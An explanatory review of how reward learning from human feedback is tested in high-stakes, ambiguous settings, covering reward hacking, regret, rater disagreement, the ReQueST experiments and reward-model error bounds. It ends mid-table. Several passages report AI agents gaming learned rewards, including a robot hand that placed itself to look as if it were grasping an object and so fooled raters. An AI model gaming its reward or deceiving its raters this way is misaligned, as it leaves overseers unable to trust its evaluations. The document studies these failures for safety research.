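# Testing reward learning from human feedback where stakes are high and objectives are unclear

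## Learned rewards, high stakes and unclear objectives

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for tasks whose goals are hard to write as a formula. People give feedback on examples of behaviour, a statistical model learns to predict their judgements, and an agent (a program that takes actions) then trains on the model's scores as if they were the goal. Engineers have used reward learning in robotics, game playing and image generation. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By 2023, when Casper, Davies and colleagues surveyed RLHF's weaknesses in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it had become the main way to adapt large language models before release.

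Many tests of these methods used tasks such as reading handwritten digits, steering a point across a square, or driving a car in a video game. In these tasks, the correct reward is already written in code and mistakes do no harm. Neither is true in hospitals or on public roads, so it is unclear how far success in a game justifies trusting the methods there.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot with three rooms to clean. The *state* is the situation at one moment, in this case where the robot is and which rooms are still dirty. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as driving to the kitchen or switching on the vacuum. The *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each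 state. A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions, such as one afternoon's cleaning.

The *reward* is a number attached to each step. For example, the owner might count one point for every room that ends up clean. The sum of rewards along a trajectory is its return, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Many versions also discount future rewards, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point earned ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

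A reward of one point per room cleaned is easy to program, but it doesn't penalise a robot for breaking the vase on the hall table. Rewards for other household jobs are harder to program. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg, where a programmer would have to express a good result as a function of the robot's sensor readings. Most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg but could not write that function.

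### The reward-learning loop

Reward learning has three steps: collect feedback, fit a reward model to it, and optimise a policy against the reward model. In the version that Christiano and colleagues made standard, a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person may also call them equally good, or decline to compare them, which excludes the pair from the data. The reward model, a neural network, learns to predict these choices, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards. The new policy's behaviour supplies new clips, and the cycle repeats.

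Reward learning is attractive because it requires little human feedback. Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. For the rest, the reward model's predictions replace human judgment, so much depends on how accurate they are.

To get from choices to numbers, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of predicted rewards over clip A, and R(B) for clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is

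P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))].

If the sums are 3 and 1, then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) is about 2.7, so the probability is 20.1/22.8, or about 0.88. Sums of 103 and 101 also give 0.88, because only the difference matters. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using only the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the worked case that is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if the person chose B, so unexpected choices change the model most. The formula implies that people almost never err when the gap in reward is large, but real raters make mistakes at a steady rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance of a purely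 random answer, which lowers the predicted probability of choosing A from 0.88 to 0.84.

### Three ways to measure a failure

A reward model is a *proxy reward*, which the agent trains on in place of the *true reward* that the experimenter finally judges it by. *Reward hacking* occurs when behaviour scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues illustrate this with the cleaning robot. The true reward is one point for each of three rooms cleaned, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never reverses the true order in this way. Leaving something out of a proxy is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell in advance when.

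*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacking into two overlapping types. In the first, the scoring rule is flawed, and the agent satisfies it in a way its designers did not intend. In the second, the rule is reasonable, but the agent bypasses the task through a bug or a missing constraint in the environment. Fixing the scoring rule does not fix the environment, or vice versa.

*Regret* is the true reward of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's actual policy. If the best robot earns 3 by cleaning every room, a robot that earns 1 by cleaning only the attic has a regret of 2. Regret measures the agent's behavior rather than the accuracy of the reward model's predictions, and theorists have proved that a small prediction error can occur alongside high regret.

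One reason a learned reward can diverge from the intended objective is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it later meets. For example, a robot trained in a bungalow may be sold to someone whose house has stairs. Training itself also causes shift, because as the policy improves on the proxy, it reaches states that no rater has seen. Casper and colleagues point out that the reward model tends to be least accurate in the states the policy learns to reach.

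### What makes stakes high

Regret measures a poor result and a disaster on the same scale, which is adequate for a game. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) give two examples where this is inadequate: a self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards, and a surgical robot cannot undo a fatal mistake. They note that nearly all theory of sequential decisions assumes errors are recoverable, for instance by limiting how low the reward can go or by resetting the world after each attempt. Under that assumption, an agent can safely try everything once.

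In Liaw and Plaut's own model, the agent chooses on each round either to abstain, for a reward of 0, or to act, for a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. They prove that if unfamiliar enough inputs can turn up, an agent that always acts on the first round can have infinite expected regret, however well it behaves later.

Paul Christiano's essay *Low Stakes Alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Suppose one decision can lose at most ρ, and the system makes k decisions before engineers can retrain it on fresh data. The damage before correction can then reach about ρk, and stakes are low when that product is small compared with the total value at issue. A film recommender is low-stakes because the bad suggestions it makes after a distribution shift do little harm before retraining fixes them. Retraining afterward is not enough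 for a car on a public road, because a single bad decision can kill someone.

A high-stakes setting is one where a single error can do great, irreversible harm. The cases that matter are usually also rare, so ordinary data collection often misses them. A fault that occurs once in ten thousand trips has about a 90% chance of being absent from a thousand recorded trips. Someone has to anticipate such a fault when the stakes are high, because engineers can't wait for it to appear as they could in a low-stakes setting.

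How bad must an outcome be to count as a catastrophe? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that regret cannot answer, since a policy can fall well short of the best and still leave people better off than before. They propose two other reference points. The *baseline value* is what people would get with no agent deployed at all, and anything below it is harm. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, though, and a broken vase is hardly a catastrophe. So they add an *orthogonal value*: roughly, the worth of a world whose arrangement has nothing to do with human preferences. For a city built in the game Minecraft, that would be a random jumble of blocks. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

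V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

In the toy grid world, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that reduces the value to 3.9 has removed half of what people had. The definition requires an estimate of the baseline, which is easy to get for a grid and much harder for a health service. But it does establish that a high-stakes test should report performance relative to both doing nothing and the best possible result.

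In an earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers could usually fix the objective. They argue that catastrophe comes from an extraordinarily competent agent pursuing a fixed wrong goal, and that simple or random behaviour is safe under the conditions they study. If so, an agent can pass a safety test simply because it isn't competent enough to cause a catastrophe.

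### Three kinds of ambiguity

"Unclear objective" covers three different troubles, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes the feedback fits several objectives equally well. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls the set of all rewards consistent with the feedback the *feasible set*. Each new comparison can shrink this set, but most popular methods then pick an arbitrary member and treat it as the truth. The paper instead proposes choosing the option whose worst result across the set is least bad. This gives a guarantee, but it can be a weak one when the feedback carries little information about the decision.

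More data may not help, because *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that the summed-reward version of Bradley–Terry can fail to identify the right reward function even when the labels contain no noise. For example, suppose a robot must leave a building, and the task ends once it is out. One reward function gives −1 for every step inside, and another gives +1. They differ by a constant per step, which cancels when two clips of equal length are compared, so both functions predict the same preferences. But the best policy is to leave at once under the first function and never to leave under the second.

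This kind of ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward function leads to the same behaviour, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Doubling all the rewards, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged. But they also show that if the agent's new environment lets it reach very different states from the old one, the feedback guarantees nothing about the learned reward there.

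In the trolley problem, a train is heading for some people, and the driver can divert it to another track where there may be others. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this problem to compare a consequentialist, who harms as few people as possible, with a deontologist, who will not steer the train into anyone. The numbers of people in the table are illustrative.

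| People on current track | People on other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist | Same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | stay | stay | yes |
| 3 | 0 | divert | divert | yes |
| 1 | 4 | stay | stay | yes |
| 5 | 1 | divert | stay | no |

The rules give different answers only when the current track holds more people and the other track is not empty. If the training data contains only the first three layouts, we can't tell which rule the person follows, even from a million labels, and a reward model that is always right on those layouts may still choose wrongly in the fourth. Reddy and colleagues designed their algorithm, ReQueST, to synthesise rare cases of this kind and ask the user about them.

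Asking a person a question only helps if they can answer it, and raters sometimes cannot tell good behaviour from bad. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The raters saw flat images, and the hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping it. Raters who miss information can also rank options in the wrong order. In another example from the same survey, a rater always scores option A as 1. The rater scores option B as 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its value in the other 60% and scores it 0. A wins most comparisons, although B's average score is 4. Low stakes do not prevent this problem. Christiano's essay warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of tiny changes, each too obscure for people to understand.

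Finally, raters who see everything may still disagree. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three well-known language-model projects, among raters or between raters and researchers. The standard reward model doesn't distinguish this kind of disagreement from error. A predicted preference of 0.88 for A could equally describe one person who chooses B by mistake about one time in eight, or a hundred people of whom 88 always choose A and 12 always choose B. Averaging out mistakes is sensible, but averaging out the views of those 12 people lets the majority decide and leaves no record of the disagreement in the data. This would happen with the fourth trolley layout, since people who understand it give different answers.

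### Scoring a test without an answer key

Scoring a test requires a right answer to compare with, and an ambiguous objective may not have an agreed one. Christiano and colleagues faced this problem in 2017 and evaluated their method in two ways. For tasks that already had a reward formula, where the method is least needed, they hid the formula from the learner and measured precisely how much true reward the agent earned. For tasks without a formula, which they called "the situation where our approach would be practically useful", they stated the goal in words, had a person judge the behaviour and published videos.

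Hiding a known formula works for some purposes. The experimenter can even replace the person with a *simulated user*, a program that answers every query from the formula. Someone studying feedback that fits several objectives can use the deontologist's rule as the hidden formula, show the learner only common layouts, and then test it with five people on one track and one on the other. Someone studying raters with poor sight can blur what the raters see and keep a clear view for scoring. Hiding a formula doesn't work for studying disagreement, because there is no agreed formula to hide. An experimenter who writes down one formula for the trolley has chosen a side in the dispute, and a perfect score shows only that the learner recovered that choice.

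How serious this is depends on whether a right answer exists in principle. Marklund and colleagues assume that designers could specify their own preferences given enough time, so an answer key would be slow to produce but possible. Casper and colleagues doubt that one reward function can capture even a single person's preferences, which shift with context and over time, and they regard trying to represent a whole society with one function as a basic mistake.

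The usual fallback is to train a policy on the reward model and ask people to rate the result. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so whatever fooled the raters during training is likely to fool them again, as the robot hand would if they watched it through the same camera.

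## Digits, navigation and car racing with a simulated user

Reddy and colleagues designed ReQueST to learn what people want without letting an agent do damage while it learns. They tested it with a simulated user and scored the agent with the same reward function that generated the user's answers. The three tasks were naming handwritten digits, moving a point across a square and driving a car in a video game. ReQueST outperformed earlier methods, but none of the tasks was dangerous, and the experimenters chose the penalty for each mistake.

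### How ReQueST works

In the usual reward-learning loop, people rate clips of what the agent has already done. If the behaviour is dangerous, the harm comes before the feedback, since the agent has to drive into a ditch before anyone can label the ditch as bad. Reddy et al. (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe this as the safe exploration problem. They address what they consider its hardest version, where the agent initially knows neither how its environment works nor which states are unsafe. The user knows the rewards and the unsafe states, but the user's time is scarce.

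ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation", generates simulated clips of behaviour, some showing accidents, and the user labels them. A reward model learns from the labels, ReQueST uses that model to generate more useful clips, and the cycle repeats. The agent acts in the real environment only once the user is satisfied with the reward model.

Making an imaginary clip takes two models. A *generative model* produces plausible starting states, and a *dynamics model* predicts which state will follow a given action. Both learn from recordings of the environment, which don't need reward labels. For the car-racing game, one neural network compresses each frame into a short list of numbers and can turn the list back into a picture. Another network predicts how the list will change as the car steers, accelerates or brakes. Chaining these predictions together produces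 a video of an imaginary drive.

Leike and Reddy suggest making the recordings from random behaviour or from an expert's safe demonstrations. In a follow-up with human contractors, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues point out that the original study learned its dynamics from random exploration, which can itself be unsafe. Random steering is fine in a video game, but a hospital can't prescribe drugs at random to collect training data. Expert demonstrations avoid this problem, although a model trained only on careful work may be poor at predicting accidents.

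The user labels each step of a clip as good, unsafe or neutral. The reward model is a classifier that predicts these labels, and the experimenters assign a fixed reward to each label. In the navigation task, "good" is worth 1, "unsafe" is worth −10 and "neutral" is worth 0. The predicted reward for a step weights these constants by the predicted probabilities:

predicted reward = P(good) × 1 + P(unsafe) × (−10) + P(neutral) × 0.

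If the classifier gives a step a 70% chance of being good, 10% of being unsafe and 20% of being neutral, the predicted reward is 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3. The agent would do better to stay somewhere neutral, even though the step is seven times as likely to be good as unsafe.

The classifier is an *ensemble* of several neural networks trained on the same labels, and ReQueST averages their predictions. Such networks tend to agree about situations like those in their training data and to differ about unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement is a rough measure of what the reward model has yet to learn. ReQueST calculates it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It computes the divergence between each network's prediction and the ensemble's average, then takes the mean of these divergences. For example, if one of two networks gives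 a step a 90% chance of being unsafe and the other gives it 10%, with "good" making up the rest, their average is 50% and their disagreement is about 0.37. If both networks predict 50%, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero.

### Choosing which clips to show

ReQueST searches for useful clips instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. It starts with an imaginary trajectory and adjusts it little by little to raise one of four scores, each meant to produce a different kind of clip. On the project's website, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues show examples from the car-racing game.

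| What the clip maximises | Why the user's label is useful | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within the ensemble | It settles a case the reward model is unsure about | Drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | It exposes states that the reward model overrates | Drives along the road and takes a turn |
| Negative predicted reward | It supplies examples of unsafe states | Leaves the road as fast as possible |
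| Novelty | It covers states unlike those already labelled | Stays still |

Maximising predicted reward can catch reward hacking before deployment. ReQueST searches the simulation for states that the reward model overrates, and the user's labels correct the model. But this only works for exploits that the dynamics model can represent. If the real environment has a bug that never showed up in the recordings, the agent may still find it after deployment.

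The search can also produce clips that are informative but make no sense. ReQueST therefore adds a term for realism and looks for the clip τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

Here J is one of the four scores, and p(τ) is the probability of the clip under the generative and dynamics models. The constant λ sets how much realism counts. Suppose clip A has a score of 0.9 and a log probability of −12, while clip B has a score of 0.6 and a log probability of −8. A has the higher total when λ is 0.05 (0.3 versus 0.2), but B does when λ is 0.1 (−0.2 versus −0.3).

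When Reddy and colleagues tuned ReQueST towards informative clips, most of the car's behaviour stayed broadly the same but looked less realistic. The exception was the novelty clip, where the car headed for the white void beyond the edge of the map instead of staying still. A simulated user will label the void easily, but a person might not recognise it.

Leike and Reddy report that the best balance between realism and information varied from task to task, and that the usefulness of each kind of clip depended on both the task and the amount of training data collected. This makes ReQueST harder to use on a new problem. Reddy and colleagues could compare settings because they had the correct reward to score them with. Someone who needs ReQueST because no correct reward is available would have to choose the settings another way.

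Once the reward model is ready, the agent plans with the dynamics model. It simulates possible sequences of actions, adds up the predicted rewards for each, carries out the start of the best sequence, and then plans again from its new state. Engineers call this *model-predictive control*. An agent can use it to avoid a crash it has never experienced, provided the dynamics model predicts the crash and the reward model assigns it a low reward.

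Later methods still use questions about imaginary situations. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also changes the surroundings, for example from grass to gravel on a delivery robot's route, and was tested in a user study.

### Handwritten digits

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with baselines adapted from earlier work. In these baselines, the user gave feedback on behaviour in the training environment, either random trajectories or those with the highest predicted reward.

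The simplest task used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The agent had to name the digit in a picture, and each picture was a separate problem, so the task required no planning. The training environment contained the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment contained 0 to 4. The simulated user named the digit in any picture, including pictures that ReQueST had generated.

A baseline that requests labels only for training images never gets one for a zero or a three. ReQueST could also generate images of the missing digits and request labels for those, and its reward model transferred better to the test. It could do this only because its generative model had learned to produce those digits. If a rare drug reaction is missing from a hospital's records, a simulator trained on those records probably won't generate it, and nobody will be asked to label it.

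The digits task tests distribution shift but doesn't involve high stakes. Mistaking a 3 for a 2 is no worse than any other mistake, and the agent's answer doesn't affect which picture comes next.

### Navigation with a trap

In the navigation task, a point moves within a square and can be at any pair of coordinates between 0 and 1. A circular goal is near the lower-left corner, and a circular trap is near the upper-right. The simulated user labels a position as good if it is inside the goal, unsafe if inside the trap, and neutral anywhere else.

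The agent starts at the lower left in training and at the upper right in the test. In training, the baselines find the goal almost immediately and stop exploring, so the user never gets to label the trap. In the test, the agent starts close to the trap and has to get past it to reach the goal.

ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never crashed. The baselines had a 75% failure rate. Leike and Reddy's maps of the predicted rewards show why. ReQueST's map has accurate boundaries for the goal and the trap, while the baselines' maps have no trap and extend the goal too far.

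Their charts also show that ReQueST's crash rate fell from about 90% to around zero as the user answered more questions, while its success rate fluctuated between about 60% and 80%. So even when the agent had stopped crashing, it neither crashed nor reached the goal in a fifth or more of the test runs. That might be acceptable for a delivery robot, since a late parcel is better than an accident. In an emergency ward, failing to act can be as harmful as acting badly, and a crash rate alone would not show how often the agent fails to act.

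Reddy and colleagues repeated the training three times with different random seeds. If one training run in five produced a reward model with a gap in the trap, all three runs would still come out well about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). The difference between no crashes and a 75% failure rate is so large that ReQueST was almost certainly safer than the baselines on this task. But three runs are too few to show that its crash rate is close enough to zero for a task where a crash would kill someone.

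When Reddy and colleagues removed the shift between training and test, ReQueST did no better than the baselines. One would expect this if the agent always starts near the goal, because it can then do well without knowing that the trap exists. ReQueST's advantage here came from preparing for places that training would not otherwise have covered. That is valuable in practice, since engineers rarely know in advance what will change after deployment. But the task was well suited to showing this advantage, because the only hidden danger was right next to the new starting point.

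### Car Racing

The third task was Car Racing, a video game in which the player sees the car and track from above and controls the steering, accelerator and brakes. The game's documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, calls it "the easiest control task to learn from pixels". Each episode generates a new track and starts with the car at rest in the middle of the road.

The game's own reward divides 1,000 points equally among the tiles of the track, subtracts 0.1 for every frame, and subtracts 100 if the car goes far off the track. It has no separate penalty for driving on the grass. Reddy and colleagues instead gave +10 for each new patch of road and −1 for going off the road. Their simulated user labelled new patches as good, driving off the road as unsafe, and everything else as neutral.

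Starting states did not shift between training and test, but ReQueST still did better than the baselines. Its reward peaked near 1,700, while theirs stayed below 1,000. Car Racing is much harder to explore than a small square, which explains the apparent conflict with the result of removing the shift. Random steering rarely produces a well-driven corner, so a baseline that relies on it has few good examples to learn from. ReQueST can create clips of skilful driving, and of the car leaving the road, without waiting for either to happen.

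We can't tell from a total score of 1,700 how safely the car drove, because it could have visited 170 new patches without touching the grass, or 200 new patches with 300 steps on the grass. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes a rerun of ReQueST on this game with real users, and reports the share of steps on the grass separately from the score.

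They also argue that the game's reward formula cannot label imaginary states, because it applies to the real game and not to the simulation a neural network has learned. The game tracks the real car's exact position, but a generated frame may show a blurred car on a road that doesn't exist. If they are right, any simulated user for this task has to rely on an approximation, even though it is meant to give perfect answers.

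### The constants decide how much danger is acceptable

Calling a state "unsafe" doesn't determine how hard the agent will try to avoid it. That depends on the constants the experimenters choose.

Suppose an agent can stay in a neutral state and receive nothing, or take a step that will turn out to be either good or unsafe. Let q be the probability that it is unsafe, g the reward for a good step and u the size of the penalty for an unsafe one. The expected reward for taking the step is

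(1 − q) × g − q × u,

which is positive only if q is less than g / (g + u). In the navigation task this limit is 1/11, so the agent should take the step if the chance of "unsafe" is below about 9%. In Car Racing the limit is 10/11, and the agent should take the step even if there is a 90% chance that it is unsafe.

| Setting | Good | Unsafe | Highest chance of "unsafe" worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
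| Navigation | +1 | −10 | about 9% |
| Car Racing | +10 | −1 | about 91% |
| Hypothetical task with a one-in-a-million limit | +1 | −999,999 | 0.0001% |

In Car Racing, ten steps on the grass cancel out one new patch of road, so a short cut across the grass is worth taking if it takes fewer than ten steps. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained one agent directly on this reward, without a reward model, and it still spent some time on the grass. The agent was trained to maximise its total score, and a car can make up for leaving the road by driving further.

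The calculation follows a method from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) for checking whether a reward function permits more risk than people accept. The method considers three possible trips: the car crashes halfway, stays parked, or arrives safely. It then finds the crash risk at which the reward function gives driving and staying parked the same expected score. Driving at any higher risk should be worse than staying parked.

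They could do this for nine published reward functions. Seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway than to staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 does. One was for a racing video game, which they say shouldn't be held to real-world standards. The others were for research on autonomous driving, so unrealistic constants also appear outside toy tasks.

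Making the penalty much larger, the obvious solution, can stop an agent from learning. A beginner crashes often, and if the penalty is large enough, its best option is not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive fairly well, or gradually increasing the penalty to its proper value. Rahtz and colleagues ran into this problem with a conventional agent they trained for comparison. It learned with a penalty of 1 for falling off an edge, but training failed to converge with penalties of 5 and 10.

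A learned reward model makes large penalties even harder to use. Suppose the classifier gives every harmless step a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. With a penalty of 10, this error lowers the predicted reward by 0.01, which makes little difference. With a penalty of 999,999, it lowers the predicted reward by about 1,000. Because no good step is worth more than 1, the agent's choices would then depend mostly on tiny errors in the classifier. For the one-in-a-million limit to work, the reward model would need to distinguish a risk of one in a million from a risk of one in a thousand. ReQueST's success with a penalty of 10 doesn't show that its reward model could do this.

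### What a perfect user leaves untested

Unlike real people, the simulated user never makes mistakes or feels unsure. Mistakes about dangerous clips matter most. When Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately corrupted the answers to queries involving unsafe states, all the preference-based methods they tested collapsed. Someone looking at a blurry clip might also be unable to tell whether the car has left the road, but they can't say so because the only available answers are good, unsafe and neutral.

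Suppose raters watch a car cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room, and half of them label it good and half unsafe. With enough of these labels, all the networks in the ensemble should learn to predict 50% for each. The networks then agree with each other, so the search for uncertain cases moves on to other behavior, even though the raters are still divided. The predicted reward for crossing the line is −4.5 with the navigation constants, so the agent avoids it, but +4.5 with the Car Racing constants, so the agent crosses. The choice of constants therefore decides which raters the agent follows, and whoever made that choice may not have known that the raters disagreed.

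The trolley problem, which people may answer differently, was one of the motivating examples for ReQueST, but none of the three tasks involves this kind of disagreement. Navigation tests a simpler ambiguity. Labels from the lower-left corner don't show whether the square has a trap at the upper right, but a single question about that spot resolves this because the simulated user knows where the trap is.

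The dangers are also easy to see. A single frame shows whether the car is on the grass, and a pair of coordinates shows whether the point is in the trap. Many real dangers depend on information that isn't in the picture. A photograph of two cars on a motorway doesn't show how fast they are going, and a patient who looks well may be allergic to the drug a doctor is about to give them. Rahtz and colleagues explicitly assume that people can recognise unsafe states, or at least the states around them. They think this is reasonable for most tasks of current practical interest, but warn that future AI systems might tamper with things in ways that people can't detect.

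Finally, harm in these tasks is immediate. The car loses a point when it goes onto the grass, and it can carry on as before once it is back on the road. A drug, by contrast, might relieve pain today and damage the liver over the following year. Prescribing it is the dangerous decision, but a user who sees only the prescription and the patient's relief would probably label that decision as good. Labels for individual steps work badly when the consequences come much later, even if the user is careful and honest.

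Reddy and colleagues deliberately kept the tests simple. Assuming a perfect user isolates the method, because the raters can't be to blame if ReQueST fails. They meant the navigation task as a sanity check, and it was simple enough that they could compare the predicted reward with the correct one across the whole square, which would be impossible for city traffic.

This is a good defence of the experiments as a comparison between ways of choosing questions. All the methods had access to the same perfect answers, so answer quality can't explain why ReQueST found the trap and the baselines didn't. The defence is weaker if the aim is to predict how ReQueST would perform with people. ReQueST is designed to generate unusual clips, which people may find harder to label than ordinary ones, and experiments with a simulated user can't measure that difficulty.

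Leike and Reddy say they had only shown ReQueST to work in "simulated domains with relatively simple dynamics", and that the models it needs can be hard to obtain for more complex visual environments. They suggested trying it next in 3D worlds with more realistic physics and other agents. Reddy and colleagues identify a further limit in tasks such as managing a public transit system or planning a sequence of drug treatments, where decisions have long-term consequences and too much is going on for a user to judge the agent's performance reliably. A new timetable might shorten queues on one line this week and cause overcrowding on another months later. Choosing better clips would not help much with that, because the user still wouldn't know which label to give.

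## What theory and statistics say a test can establish

Researchers can test a learned reward by measuring how well the reward model predicts feedback it has not seen, or by training an agent on it and scoring the agent's behaviour, as Reddy and colleagues did with ReQueST. Both tests use a sample of situations, which may leave out the rare one where the reward model is badly wrong. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can be very accurate on average and still lead an agent to terrible behaviour. Watching the agent catches some of these cases, but it takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that failures occur in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes.

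### Low error with high regret

Suppose an agent must choose one of 1,000 outcomes, and the feedback covers all of them equally. The true rewards run from −100 for a single disaster to +1 for the best outcome. The reward model is exactly right about 999 outcomes, but it predicts +2 for the disaster.

The error on the disaster is 102 points. Averaged over 1,000 outcomes, it is 0.102, or about 0.1% of the 101-point range of true rewards. But an agent that maximises predicted reward will choose the disaster every time, because its prediction of +2 is the highest. The agent gets −100 when it could have had +1, so it loses the entire range.

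Fluri and colleagues call this an *error–regret mismatch*. It happens because optimisation changes how often each outcome occurs. The disaster is one in 1,000 outcomes in the feedback, but every outcome once the agent has trained. A program that reads X-rays doesn't have this problem, since its answers don't affect which patients come in next.

Testing the reward model on new feedback from the same source doesn't help much. If a disaster makes up one in 1,000 outcomes, a test set of 1,000 random outcomes has a 37% chance of missing it. If the disaster appears once and is the only outcome the reward model misjudges, the model is still 99.9% accurate on the test set, which most engineers would consider excellent.

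### How small the error has to be

Fluri and colleagues measure regret on a scale from 0, for the best possible policy, to 1, for the worst. They fix a permitted average error ε, as a fraction of the reward range, and a regret limit L. They call a data distribution *safe* if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L, and unsafe if even one such model does not.

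Their first result is reassuring. If the data give every combination of state and action some chance of appearing, there is always an error small enough to keep regret below the limit. It is enough that

ε < [(1 − γ) / √2] × [range of returns / range of rewards] × (probability of the rarest combination) × L.

Here γ is the discount factor, and the range of returns is the gap between the best and worst policies. The first two factors multiply to at most 0.71, so the error limit depends mostly on how rare the rarest combination is. With 1,000 equally common outcomes and a regret limit of a tenth, the average error must be below about 0.007% of the reward range. The reward model in the example had about 14 times this error. With a million combinations, the error limit is at most 0.000007%. Fluri and colleagues also show that the bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not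 relax it much.

For a fixed permitted error ε, many data distributions are unsafe. It is enough that the states and actions of some bad policy together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can then greatly overestimate that policy's rewards while being correct everywhere else, and its average error barely increases.

Sometimes no data distribution is safe. Suppose ε is 1% and there are 100 bad policies that have no states and actions in common. However the raters divide their attention, at least one of them gets no more than 1% of it. In a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. It could write a harmful answer in any language, or with a cat emoji in place of every space. Raters can't see every style often enough, so the reward model may overrate a harmful answer written in one of them.

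These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model with a low error exists, but not how likely a neural network is to learn it. A network that had learned to recognise similar disasters would probably not give this one the top score. Fluri also notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. But an engineer who wants to rely on a low average error needs some other reason to believe that the remaining errors are harmless.

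Fluri and colleagues found an exact test for safety when nothing restrains the policy. The test is a set of linear inequalities that the data distribution must satisfy. Calculating the inequalities requires the true reward and a full description of the environment, so the test is practical only for toy problems.

Another approach is to change the training through *off-policy correction*, which gives more weight to feedback on behaviour that the new policy produces often. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives error bounds for reward models trained this way. In the example, feedback on the disaster would count for more as the agent began to choose it. The method still needs at least one label for the disaster, because it only reweights existing feedback.

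Another option is to train for the worst case instead of the average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers agents that learn a proxy goal and then meet situations where it conflicts with the true one. If such situations make up 0.1% of training, an agent can fail in all of them and still have a nearly perfect average. The paper proves that maximising average value permits this failure, and that minimising the worst expected regret across situations rules it out. However, regret is a loss of true reward, so the method still requires a way to measure that reward.

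### What regularisation repairs

Developers of language models usually *regularise* the policy, which means penalising it for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty is a constant λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. The best policy under this penalty chooses each outcome with a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(predicted reward / λ).

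Because of the exponential, overrating an outcome does much more damage than underrating it by the same amount. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that standard measures of prediction error therefore don't match what a reward model is for.

Suppose the reference policy in the earlier example chooses all 1,000 outcomes equally often. Of the 999 that the reward model gets right, 499 are worth +1 and 500 are worth 0.

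| Penalty weight λ | Chance of the disaster | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.16% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.40% | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.90 | −0.42 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 1.22 | −22 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.98 | −98 |

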